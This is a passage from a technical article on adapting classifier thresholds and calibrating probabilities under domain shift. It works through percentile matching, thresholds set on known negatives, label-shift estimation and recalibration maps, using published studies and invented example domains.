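The operator of a content filter faces a similar choice. Refitting the map every month would keep the share of flagged messages constant, which would hide a real rise in abuse. If the operator fitted the map once and kept it, the rise would be visible, though perhaps not at its true size.

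### Carrying text filters to other languages

Developers of multilingual datasets have tested percentile matching on a large scale. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, extended the pipeline behind the English FineWeb dataset to more than 1,000 languages. Its filters mostly use simple measures of a text, such as average word length, and a threshold that suits English can be useless elsewhere. Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones, for example, and German words have more. They compared five ways of setting the thresholds for a new language:

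- English keeps the English threshold.
- MeanStd puts the threshold the same number of standard deviations from the mean as in English.
- Quantile removes the same share of text as the English threshold removes in English.
- 10Tail removes exactly 10% of a reference collection.
- MedianRatio scales the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

Quantile is the one-point version of quantile mapping, and MeanStd is the one-point version of matching the mean and standard deviation. The researchers calculated the thresholds from either Wikipedia or Common Crawl and tested them in nine languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. For each usable combination of filter group and method, they trained one small language model per language, 207 in all, and ranked the results. The table gives average ranks over the nine languages. Lower is better, and the worst possible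 rank is 8 for the first two groups and 7 for the third.

| Filter group | What it measures | Best method | Its rank | Best rank for Quantile | Rank without filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb Quality | Line endings, lines per word | 10Tail on Wikipedia | 3.00 | 3.56 | 7.00 |
| Gopher Quality | Word length, non-alphabetic words | Quantile on Wikipedia | 3.22 | 3.22 | 6.33 |
| Gopher Repetition | Repeated lines and phrases | MeanStd on Common Crawl | 2.22 | 4.00 | 6.22 |

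Filtering with adapted thresholds clearly beat no filtering, but matching percentiles was the best way to adapt them in only one of the three groups of filters. For the repetition filters, matching percentiles did barely better than the unchanged English thresholds, which had a rank of 4.22. The unchanged thresholds were left out of the comparison for the other two groups, because in at least one language a single filter would have removed more than 75% of the text or none of it. These results concern measures such as word length, so they are only indirect evidence about the scores of a learned classifier.

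Calculating the thresholds on Wikipedia also weakens the assumption. A given percentile only has to mean the same thing in the English and Swahili Wikipedias, not across the whole web. But a reference collection can have faults. When Penedo and colleagues used Wikipedia to list the most common words in Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers, many of the words were English, because editors had copied articles from the English Wikipedia without translating them. A filter based on that list kept most of a 2-terabyte collection of supposed Dagbani, much of it English and German. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text, the same filter removed more than 99% of the collection.

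FineWeb2 does include one learned classifier, GlotLID, which identifies a document's language and outputs a confidence score. Penedo and colleagues removed different shares of the documents with the lowest scores and trained a model on what was left each time. Arabic did best with about 5% removed and Swahili with 50% to 70% removed. Swahili's average test score rose from 8.8% with nothing removed to 9.7% with 5% removed and 11.6% with 70% removed. Hindi scored 9.8% with 5% or 10% removed but 8.7% with half removed. Any single percentile would therefore have been a poor choice for at least one of these languages. Swahili probably needed more removed because far more of the documents labelled Swahili were in another language, which would make this a difference in prevalence, as in domain C.

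They settled on a threshold one standard deviation below each language's median confidence, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. It fell within the best range for seven of the nine languages.

*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports a similar result for quality classifiers. Keeping the top 15% of French pages instead of the top 10% raised a model's average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1%, and the same change in Spanish raised it from 38.6% to 39.0%. Arabic did best with 56% kept, partly because the collection was so small that the researchers had to repeat the top 10% of pages ten times to get enough text. The differences are also small, and changing the classifier's random seed moved the average by 0.8 points in French and 0.3 in Arabic.

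### When the content really differs

Quantile mapping treats two languages fairly only if their web pages are equally good, and they may not be. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to label documents on 18 properties, including educational value, commercial bias and depth of reasoning, and applied them to six European languages in FineWeb2. All six had gone through the same pipeline, but their content differed, most of all in commercial bias and information density and less in educational value. The researchers think these differences probably reflect what people publish in each language.

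Idahl and colleagues conclude that no single threshold suits every language. If scores differ because page quality differs between languages, as they suggest, their evidence also counts against a single percentile, which would keep weak pages in one language and discard better ones in another. But the labelling model may itself be harsher in some languages. They checked it against another language model, not against people, and say their samples may be too small to detect such variation.

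The comparison of German sources avoids the language problem. The model rated 21.4% of documents in FinePDFs, a collection of text from PDF files, as excellent, compared with 2.4% in the German part of FineWeb2. If a developer kept the top tenth of each, all the documents kept from FinePDFs would be excellent, but the developer would lose more than half of that collection's excellent documents. At most 24% of the documents kept from FineWeb2 would be excellent. The labelling model might rate PDF documents higher for their style, but that seems unlikely to explain all of a ninefold difference.

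The reason scores differ between domains determines whether a separate cutoff for each domain works better than one cutoff for the whole pool. Suppose an operator takes 10,000 inputs from each of two domains and can flag 2,178 in all. The table gives the number of true positives among the flagged inputs.

| Domains | Top 10.9% of each domain | One cutoff for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,280 | 1,160 |
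| A and C | 1,700 | 2,000 |

Separate cutoffs gain about 120 positives when the domains differ by an offset in their scores and lose about 300 when they differ in prevalence. They also fix every domain's enrichment at 1, even if it should be higher.

In *HERMES*, Qiao, Min and colleagues (2026) sorted about 50 million documents by meaning into a very large number of groups, at three levels of detail. They gave each group its own cutoff, taking the 30% of its documents with the highest FineWeb-Edu scores. They then trained billion-parameter models and averaged their accuracy over four families of tests.

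| Number of groups | Top 30% of each group | All documents, equal weight for each group |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 40.5% | 40.3% |
| About 65,000 | 42.2% | 39.7% |
| About 130,000 | 39.9% | 39.9% |

With 65,000 groups, selecting the top 30% gained 2.5 points over taking all documents. Qiao and colleagues point out that the two methods also weighted the groups differently, because the selected documents came from groups in proportion to their size, while the other method gave every group equal weight. Each figure comes from one training run. They didn't train a model with one cutoff for all groups, so the results can't show whether separate cutoffs were better. In the closest experiment, by Wettig and colleagues, filtering within topics and formats beat filtering the whole pool, but they had also chosen a better mix of topics.

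The gain disappeared with 130,000 groups. Qiao and colleagues suggest that the groups had become too small to rank reliably, since the median group shrank from 2,271 documents to 429. Group size can't be the whole explanation, because the top 30% of 429 documents is still about 129, enough to place the cutoff within a few percentile points. Finer groups also contain more similar documents, so more of the differences in quality lie between groups, and separate cutoffs ignore those differences. If every document had its own group, the cutoffs would ignore all differences in quality and this kind of selection would do nothing.

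### An anomaly detector on a new log system

In *Lev-3B*, Betthauser, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested percentile matching on a learned classifier. Lev-3B is a language model with 3 billion parameters that estimates the probability that a session in a computer's logs is anomalous. They trained it on logs from three supercomputers and tested it on 115,013 sessions from HDFS, a distributed file system whose logs were not used in training.

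They first chose the threshold that gave the best average F1 on the three source systems. They then adapted it to HDFS in several ways, using only the unlabelled HDFS scores, and fixed every threshold before looking at the HDFS labels. To match percentiles, they calculated the share of sessions above the threshold in each source system, took the mean or median of the three shares, and flagged the same share of HDFS sessions. They also tried thresholds between the source threshold and the one based on the mean share.

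| Threshold used on HDFS | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.433 |
| Source threshold, unchanged | 0.284 |
| One quarter of the way to the mean share | 0.431 |
| Halfway | 0.410 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.344 |
| Same percentile, mean share | 0.182 |
| Same percentile, median share | 0.346 |
| Median and interquartile range matched | 0.430 |

Full percentile matching with the mean share performed worst, and none of the corrections beat a plain threshold of 0.5. A difference in prevalence probably explains much of this. In the combined source data used to choose the threshold, 17.9% of sessions were anomalous, while the paper's calibration figures imply about 2.9% in HDFS. Flagging 17.9% of HDFS sessions would make at least five out of six alarms false and limit F1 to at most 0.28, even with a perfect ranking.

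Matching the median and interquartile range did much better. Most sessions in every system are normal, so these two statistics mainly describe the normal sessions and shift less than the top of the distribution when the number of anomalies changes.

The threshold was only part of the problem. Lev-3B's AUC on HDFS was 0.75, and it gave 2,105 of the roughly 3,400 anomalies a probability of 0.1 or less, so any threshold above 0.1 would miss those 2,105. Betthauser and colleagues ran the same test on Jev, a commercial model that ranked the sessions less well than Lev-3B. The best percentile rule raised Jev's F1 from 0.06 to 0.12, but the unchanged source threshold raised it by the same amount.

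For Lev-3B, F1 peaked at a threshold between the source threshold and the matched percentile, as would be expected if HDFS had both offset scores and fewer anomalies than the source. Moving the threshold a quarter of the way from the source value to the matched percentile was almost as good as the best result in the table, but an operator would have needed labels from HDFS to choose that point.

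## Quantile thresholds set on known negatives

Quantile mapping fails in domain C because the extra positives push up the top percentiles. An operator can avoid this by using only target-domain inputs known to be negative. They score these inputs and set the threshold at the quantile that gives the FPR they want:

t = G₀⁻¹(1 − α),

where G₀ is the CDF of the target domain's negative scores and α is the chosen FPR. This is a negative-anchored threshold. The formula doesn't involve the prevalence, so with α = 5% the threshold flags one negative in twenty whether positives are rare or common.

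The table gives the result for α = 5%, assuming the operator knows the distribution of the negatives exactly.

| Domain | Threshold | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 59% |
| B | 2.645 | 5% | 64% | 59% |
| C | 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 89% |
| B's offset with C's prevalence | 2.645 | 5% | 64% | 89% |
| D | 2.27 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| A without scores below 0 | 1.96 | 5% | 53% | 70% |

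The threshold set on known negatives moves by exactly the offset in B and does not change in C. In the domain with both changes, quantile mapping had raised the threshold to 3.63 and cut recall to 27%. Known negatives also distinguish C from the stretched domain with the same overall score distribution. They give the correct threshold in each, 1.645 in C and 2.63 in the stretched domain.

### What a fixed FPR leaves open

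Precision still depends on prevalence. If A's prevalence fell from 10% to 1%, precision at the same threshold would fall from 59% to 11%. An input that just reaches the threshold is still far more likely to be positive in C than in B, so a fixed FPR doesn't suit someone who wants to act at a fixed probability.

Recall depends on the positives, which the operator hasn't looked at. Suppose attackers change their methods so that A's positives follow N(1,1) instead of N(2,1). The negatives' scores don't change, so the threshold stays at 1.645 and the operator can't tell from them that recall has dropped from 64% to 26%.

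The method can't improve the ranking within a domain either, which is why recall in D is only 5%. Zhang and colleagues' safety probes still missed most unsafe requests after this kind of reset.

Replacing each score with the share of negatives at or above it puts several domains on one scale, which removes the offset between A and B, but equal scores would still correspond to different probabilities in A and C.

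### A score scale with fixed false positive rates

Berlin, who works at Cisco, developed a version for security classifiers. Developers retrain these classifiers often to keep up with new attacks, and each retraining changes the scores, which breaks the thresholds that other software relies on. Berlin uses only benign inputs because they are far more plentiful than attacks and change more slowly. The method has four steps:

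1. Score n benign inputs and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Assign an FPR to each rank k. The obvious choice, k/n, is slightly too high for new inputs, which exceed the k-th highest score at an average rate of k/(n + 1). Berlin uses (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), which approximates the median rate.
3. Fit a monotone curve through these pairs of FPRs and scores, so that every FPR has a threshold.
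4. Convert each FPR to a published score on a fixed scale, interpolating on the logarithm of the FPR.

On the published scale, 0.1 means an FPR of 10%, 0.3 means 1%, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. Raw scores of 3.09 in domain A and 4.09 in domain B would both become 0.5. Domain A's usual threshold of 1.645, which gives an FPR of 5%, would become 0.16. Berlin refits the curve for each new model, but an operator could also refit it for each new domain.

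Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of credit card transactions, fitting the curve to 59,706 legitimate transactions and measuring the FPR on 139,315 others. The measured rates were 10.05% for a target of 10%, 1.02% for 1%, 0.1005% for 0.1% and 0.0093% for 0.01%. At the 0.1% threshold, the classifier caught 83% of the fraud.

The close match at 0.1% was partly luck. Only about 60 of the fitting transactions scored above that threshold, so an error of 10% or 20% of the target would not have been surprising. The 0.01% result is based on 13 transactions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. It also conflicts with another figure in the paper. If 24 of the fitting transactions share the highest score, as Berlin reports, any threshold must flag either none of the fitting transactions or at least 0.04% of them.

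Both sets of transactions came from one dataset, and one model scored them all, so the test shows that the curve works on more negatives of the same kind. It doesn't show whether the curve works in a new domain, or even with a retrained model.

### How many negatives a threshold needs

If a threshold has a true FPR of p, the share of n independent negatives above it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), or about √(p/n) when p is small. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. To keep that margin within a fraction r of the FPR itself, Berlin sets

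2√(p/n) = rp, which gives n = 4/(r²p).

Setting an FPR of 0.1% to within 25% therefore takes 4/(0.0625 × 0.001) = 64,000 negatives. About 64 of them would lie above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 8, so two standard deviations are 16, a quarter of 64. For any small FPR, the number needed above the threshold is still 4/r², so an FPR ten times lower takes ten times as many negatives. For an FPR of 5%, 1,280 are enough. With only 100 negatives, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 5% could easily give one anywhere from 2% to 10%.

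The rule assumes independent negatives, but negatives often come in groups, such as messages from one user. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, proves that in large samples, groups of size m multiply the variance of the resulting rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how strongly group members tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. In a test on sentences from 946 documents, Noonan repeatedly drew whole documents totaling about 1,000 sentences. With the threshold at the median, each draw gave only as much precision as 217 independent sentences. At the 95th percentile the figure was 621, so an operator would need about 1.6 times as many sentences as the rule suggests.

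This problem is more extreme when a system compares inputs in pairs. Some systems decide whether two images show the same product, bird or car by measuring how similar the images are. A thousand different objects give 499,500 non-matching pairs, but each object appears in 999 of them, so one object that resembles many others can put a large number of pairs above the threshold. Khazem (2026), in *Identities, Not Pairs*, found that thresholds set at a quantile of such pairs' similarity scores gave FPRs of up to 2.87 times the target.

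### Setting thresholds with ten negatives

Some operators have far fewer than a thousand negatives. DCASE, an annual competition in sound analysis, includes a task on detecting faulty machines from their sound. For each machine, entrants get 990 recordings of normal operation from a source domain and 10 from a target domain. They must use one threshold for both domains, without knowing which one a test recording comes from. A threshold set at the highest score among ten negatives has an average FPR of 1/11, or about 9%, and any lower rate requires extrapolation.

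Mkrtchian (2026), in *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration*, calculates a percentile curve for each domain from its normal recordings, then shrinks it towards the curve for all 1,000 recordings:

c(s) = [n · c_domain(s) + m · c_pooled(s)] / (n + m).

Here n is the number of recordings from the domain, and m sets the strength of the shrinkage. Suppose a score is at the 60th percentile of the ten target recordings and the 98th percentile of the pool. With m = 10, the two curves have equal weight, so the score moves to the 79th percentile. With m = 0, it stays at the 60th. The source domain's curve hardly changes with m = 10 because it is based on 990 recordings. The method weights the two domains' curves by how similar the test recording is to the normal recordings from each.

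With thresholds meant to give an FPR of 10%, the average gap between the two domains' FPRs fell from 31 percentage points to 16 across 15 machines. However, the actual FPR was about 21%, and the gap widened on the seven machines used for development, largely because of a toy car. Its ten target recordings scored so high that only 6% of the faulty recordings scored above all of them, so faults that the method assigned to the target domain looked normal.

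These results are weak evidence for shrinkage itself, because Mkrtchian's recommended default has m = 0, which means no shrinkage. On the 2025 competition's evaluation machines, this default raised the official score, an average of AUC measures, from 55.8 to 59.3. The score tended to fall as m increased. The default also raised the score from 58.0 to 63.7 on the 2023 machines but barely changed it on the 2024 ones.

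Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization*, correct the scores without using domain labels. Many detectors score a recording x by its distance to the nearest normal recording. Normal recordings from the target domain tend to score too high, since the detector has few examples near them. Wilkinghoff and colleagues divide the distance to each normal recording y by the distance from y to its own nearest neighbour y₁, and take the smallest result:

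score(x) = min over y of d(x, y) / d(y, y₁).

A test recording 0.2 away from a normal one gets a value of 4 if the normal recording's nearest neighbour is 0.05 away, but only 1 if that neighbour is 0.2 away, because the same distance is more unusual where normal recordings are closer together.

On average across five detectors and four years of competition data, this raised the target-domain score from 52.8 to 60.8 and lowered the source-domain score from 65.0 to 61.0. The score for both domains together rose from 58.2 to 61.5. Mkrtchian's own implementation of the method also scored higher than the percentile curves on the 2025 evaluation machines (61.0 compared with 59.3). But the adjusted scores don't correspond to any particular FPR, so an operator still needs negatives to set the threshold.

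### Impostor recordings in speaker verification

Speaker verification systems, which check whether two recordings are of the same person, have long used negatives to correct scores. Some voices resemble many others and get high scores even against strangers. In Z-norm, the system compares the enrolled speaker's recordings with those of a cohort of other people, called impostors, and uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the resulting scores:

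normalised score = (s − μ)/σ.

*Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) describes the main variants. T-norm does the same for the test recording, S-norm averages the two normalized scores, and adaptive S-norm uses only the most similar impostors. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (2026) modifies adaptive S-norm to account for unreliable cohort recordings.

All these methods match a mean and a standard deviation, not a tail quantile. A shared threshold therefore gives every speaker the same FPR only if their impostor score distributions have the same shape. Khazem notes that the usual versions don't guarantee a particular FPR, although an operator can normalise the scores and then set a threshold that guarantees one.

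The choice of negatives for the cohort can determine whether normalisation reduces errors or increases them. Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification*, tested a system on speakers enrolled in Farsi. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. It was 2.14% without normalisation, 1.69% with a cohort of Farsi speakers, and 2.46% with a cohort from VoxCeleb, a large collection from outside the target domain.

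A cohort can also be too similar to the people the system is meant to recognise. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, an outside cohort raised correct identifications at a 1% false alarm rate by about 4 percentage points. But when the enrolled speakers served as each other's cohort, those who sounded most like the rest of the group lost most of their genuine matches.

### Contaminated and unrepresentative negatives

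*A Generative Model for Score Normalization in Speaker Recognition* (2017) states the assumption behind T-norm that nobody in the cohort is one of the speakers being compared. Every negative-anchored threshold needs the same kind of assumption, that the known negatives really are negative. If a share ε of them are in fact positives, and their scores are typical of positives, the threshold satisfies

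(1 − ε) · FPR + ε · recall = α.

Suppose an operator in domain A wants an FPR of 5%, but 5% of the supposed negatives are positive. The threshold is then 1.95 instead of 1.645, so the actual FPR is only 2.5% and recall falls from 64% to 52%. Contamination has a larger effect at lower FPR targets. With a target of 0.1%, just 1% contamination reduces the actual FPR to 0.03% and halves recall from 14% to 7%. This is a realistic problem because operators who need 64,000 negatives will often have to use traffic they only presume to be harmless.

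Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect on six image datasets with a target FPR of 1%. They compared leaving the negatives alone with two ways of cleaning them. The first removed the highest-scoring inputs, up to the known share of contamination, without checking whether they were positives. The second had people label the 50 highest-scoring inputs and removed only the positives.

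| Share of positives among the negatives | FPR without cleaning | FPR after removing the top scores | FPR after labelling the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

At 5% contamination, labelling the top 50 raised the number of positives detected by 79%, compared with 96% for a perfectly clean set. When a random sample of 50 was labelled instead and only its negatives were used, the detector flagged nothing at this target, because 50 negatives can't support an FPR below about 2% under the rule that Bashari and colleagues used.

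Removing the top scores without checking them raises the FPR because it also discards high-scoring genuine negatives. Wang (2026), in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?*, finds that trimming in general works best when the rule discards contaminated examples much more often than clean ones and chooses among the clean ones independently of their scores. A rule that removes the highest scores can't meet the second condition.

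Correctly labelled negatives can still differ from live traffic. Many organisations check only the inputs that their classifier flags, so their known negatives are all false alarms. In A, these would all score at least 1.645. A new threshold set at the 95th percentile of these false alarms would be 2.81, giving a recall of 21% and an FPR of 0.25% instead of the intended 5%.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose a fifth of B's live negatives are of a new kind that scores 1 point higher than the rest, and the operator's collection has none of them. The threshold of 2.645 then gives an FPR of 9%. Khazem saw such errors with a method that had kept the average FPR on target when the calibration and test objects came from the same population. When thresholds set on six product categories were applied to six others, the FPR ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the target. Berlin also warns that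 a change in benign traffic shifts the actual FPR at every threshold.

Noonan points out that weighting can correct for the selection if the chance that each negative was labelled is known. But no weighting can recover negatives that had no chance of being labelled, such as those below the old threshold. The safest source of negatives is a random sample of recent inputs, which people then label. In B, where 90% of inputs are negative, setting a threshold for an FPR of 5%, accurate to within a quarter of that value, would take about 1,400 labels. An FPR of 0.1% would take about 71,000.

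## Correcting probabilities for a new domain

A threshold set on known negatives controls the false positive rate, but many decisions depend on how likely an input is to be positive. A bank prices a loan by the chance of default, and a doctor may treat a patient only if the risk is above a certain level. If the calibration curve is different in the new domain, the source domain's curve gives the wrong probabilities there.

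An operator can correct the probabilities using labels from the target domain. Correcting them without labels requires an assumption about how the two domains differ.

### Adjusting for a new prevalence

Suppose that only the prevalence has changed, from π to π′. In the source domain, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a positive at score s as

π/(1 − π) · f₁(s)/f₀(s).

Under label shift, f₁ and f₀ are the same in both domains, so only the first factor changes. Dividing the target's odds by the source's cancels the second factor and leaves

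target odds = source odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

The prior odds are 1 to 9 in domain A and 2 to 3 in domain C, so they are six times as high in C. At 1.645, the odds in A are 0.404, which is a probability of 29%. Multiplying these odds by six gives odds of 2.42 in C, or a probability of 71%.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a case-control study, in which researchers recruit as many sick people as healthy ones. If a model trained on such data gives a patient a 90% chance of disease, but only 1% of a clinic's patients have it, the corrected chance is 8%. Developers often deliberately train medical models on more balanced data than a clinic would see (Flores, Smith and colleagues, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, 2025).

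The correction adds the same constant to every input's log-odds, so it doesn't change how the inputs are ranked. It has no effect in B or D, because the prevalence there is the same as in A. An input scoring 1.645 would keep its predicted probability of 29%, although the true probability is 5% in B and 10% in D.

### Estimating the prevalence from unlabelled scores

Operators often don't know the new prevalence. Saerens and colleagues estimate it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with missing data. The missing data here are the target labels. The method has four steps:

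1. Start with the source prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every target input's probability for the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In C, the estimate goes from 10% to 22%, then 31%, then 36%, and settles at 40%, the true value.

An older method needs only the share of inputs that the classifier flags. If recall and FPR are the same as in the source, then

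share flagged = π′ · recall + (1 − π′) · FPR, so

π′ = (share flagged − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

The classifier flags 28.6% of C's inputs at a threshold of 1.645. Subtracting the FPR of 5% and dividing by 0.589 gives 40%. With more than two classes, the analyst solves a set of equations by inverting the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each label to inputs from each true class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* proves error bounds for the method, which epidemiologists were using by 1966. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as it distinguishes the classes to some extent.

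The weaker the classifier, the more scores the method needs. With 1,000 scores from C, the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. If recall were 15% instead of 64%, the standard error would be 9 points. If the classifier flags a smaller share of the target than its old FPR, the estimate is negative, and analysts usually set it to zero.

Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from each class, then removed cases from the test data until one class made up 20% of it.

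| Dataset | EM estimate | Confusion-matrix estimate | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM recovered most of the available gain in accuracy. However, giving everyone the more common label would have been right 80% of the time, which is better than any of the diabetes or liver results. The researchers also created the shift by removing cases according to their class, so the label shift assumption was guaranteed to hold.

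EM uses more of the information in the scores than the confusion matrix, which reduces each score to a yes or no. With 1,000 scores from C, EM would have a standard error of 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 for inverting the confusion matrix at a threshold of 1.645. The gap is larger at a poor threshold, such as 3, where inverting the matrix would give a standard error of 4.9 points.

But EM also needs calibrated source probabilities, which neural networks often lack. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) compared the methods on handwritten digits, small photographs and retinal scans. EM did best once they had calibrated the networks on source data with a method that could also correct the average probability of each class. They also changed the starting point in step 1 from the share of positive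 labels in the source to the average predicted probability. If the two differ and EM starts from the share of labels, it estimates a change in prevalence even when nothing has changed.

In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), Garg, Wu and colleagues explain these results by showing that both methods are forms of the mixture model described earlier. EM's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower in their tests, which they attribute to the information that the confusion matrix discards.

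### When the class-conditional distributions move

Both methods rely on the source's class-conditional distributions, so they fail when those distributions change. The table gives their estimates for the invented domains, including the stretched domain, which has A's prevalence but C's overall score distribution.

| Domain | True prevalence | EM | Inversion at 0 | Inversion at 1.645 | Inversion at 3 |
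|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10% | 60% | 75% | 47% | 44% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Stretched | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In B, the offset makes both methods overestimate the share of positives, so the correction makes the probabilities worse. With EM's estimate of 60% positives, the predicted probability for an input scoring 1.645 rises from 29% to 84%, although the true probability is 5%.

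Saerens and colleagues recommend testing whether the prevalence has changed before correcting for it, because an unnecessary correction slightly lowered accuracy in their experiments. Their test compares how well the old and new prevalences explain the target's scores. The test also assumes label shift, so with enough data it would report a change in B.

The disagreement between B's estimates is a warning, since under label shift they would differ only by chance. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* describes a more general check. The analyst weights the labelled source inputs to match the estimated class proportions, then tests whether the weighted inputs are distributed like the target inputs. If the test used only scores, the stretched domain would pass, because its scores match C's exactly. A test that used other features of the inputs might reveal the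 unfamiliar format.

### Weighting the source to look like the target

Under covariate shift, the chance of a positive is the same for each input but can change for a given score. In the earlier example, 29% of A's comments scoring 1.645 were toxic, but only 13% of the new forum's were, because it had fewer insults and more friendly swearing. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each labelled source input the weight

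w(x) = Q(x)/P(x),

which is how much more common that input is in the target. At this score, insults fell from 60% of comments to 20%, so each gets a weight of 1/3. Friendly swearing rose from 40% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 2. The weighted share of toxic comments in A is then

0.6 × ⅓ × 0.45 + 0.4 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.13,

the right answer for the new forum, without any labels from it.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves that if P(y|x) is the same in both domains and every target input could also occur in the source, the weighted average of any loss over the source equals its average over the target. An analyst can therefore fit a calibration curve to the weighted source data as if it were labelled target data.

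Unequal weights make the sample less informative. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If 60 of 100 comments from A at this score have a weight of 1/3 and the other 40 have a weight of 2, the effective sample size is 60.

The method fails where the domains don't overlap. If a third of the new forum's comments at this score were coded threats, and A had none, no weighting of A's comments could show how often such threats are toxic.

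Analysts rarely know the weights and usually estimate them with a domain classifier. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of inputs from each domain, the weight for input x is c(x)/(1 − c(x)), where c(x) is the estimated probability that x comes from the target. If the classifier separates the domains perfectly, c(x) is near 0 for every source input, which leaves little reason to prefer one source input over another as a guide to the target.

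### Fitting the map on labels

With labels from the target domain, the operator can fit a map from old probabilities to new ones. Three kinds of map are common. Here, ℓ is the log-odds of the old probability, and σ is the function that turns log-odds back into a probability.

- Temperature scaling gives σ(ℓ/T) and fits one number, the temperature T. With T = 2, a probability of 80% becomes 67% and 20% becomes 33%.
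- Platt scaling gives σ(aℓ + b) and fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b.
- Isotonic regression fits any map that never decreases. It sorts the labelled inputs by score and merges neighbours whenever the share of positives would otherwise fall as the score rose. For four inputs with labels 0, 1, 0, 1 in order of score, it merges the middle two and gives probabilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope keep the ranking of examples. Isotonic regression does too, except that it can create ties. Flores and colleagues describe temperature scaling as fitting only the slope, and the label-shift correction as close to fitting only the intercept. The table shows the values of a and b that would correct A's probabilities in each invented domain.

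| Domain | Slope a | Intercept b |
|---|---|---|
| A without scores below 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 1.8 |
| D | 0 | −2.2 |
| A with every score halved | 2 | 4.2 |

Temperature scaling couldn't fully correct B, C, D or the domain with halved scores, because it always leaves a probability of 50% unchanged. It suits a model that is too confident in both directions. For example, a temperature of 2 corrects the predictions whose log-odds Baygin and colleagues doubled.

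### Why the prevalence does not determine the map

Some operators know the target's prevalence but have no individual labels. For example, a bank may have a forecast that 5% of its borrowers will default, without knowing which ones. Tasche shows that the prevalence alone isn't enough to determine the new probabilities.

Suppose half of the borrowers have low scores and half have high scores, and 10% will default overall. The two groups' chances of default could be 10% and 10%, 5% and 15%, or 0% and 20%. Each pair averages 10%, but the AUCs are 0.50, 0.64 and 0.78 respectively, because the chances determine how many defaulters and non-defaulters fall in each group.

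Tasche applied eight methods to an example with a 17-grade rating scale. In the source, 1% of borrowers default and the AUC is 0.80. The target has a very different distribution of grades and a forecast default rate of 5%.

| Method | Average probability | Implied AUC | Average square root of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every probability by one factor, capped at 100% | 5.0% | 0.95 | 0.132 |
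| Label-shift correction | 6.0% | 0.93 | 0.160 |
| Factorizable joint shift | 5.0% | 0.93 | 0.142 |
| Platt scaling with the AUC held fixed | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.179 |
| Four other methods that aim for the source AUC | 4.9% to 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.191 to 0.192 |

The label-shift correction missed the 5% target because no mixture of the source domain's defaulters and non-defaulters could produce the new domain's distribution of grades. Factorizable joint shift, which lets the distribution of inputs and the prevalence both change in a restricted way, reached 5% but still implied an AUC of 0.93.

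A rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.95 would mean that the ratings had become far better at identifying defaulters, and nothing in the example suggests that. Tasche therefore proposes choosing a map that gives the known prevalence and keeps the source AUC. The choice matters to banks because rules for how much capital they must hold use roughly concave functions of the default probability. The last column uses the square root as a simple stand-in for these functions, and its highest average is 45% above its lowest. A map that implies too high an AUC could therefore leave a bank with too little capital.

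Keeping the AUC fixed is still an assumption, though it holds in B and C. Removing A's low scores lowered the AUC from 0.92 to 0.87 without changing any probability, so a map that restored 0.92 would make correct probabilities wrong. In D, such a map would imply a ranking that the scores no longer provide. Tasche's target has no true labels either, so we can't tell from this example which method is most accurate.

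### Thirteen judges and eight kinds of question

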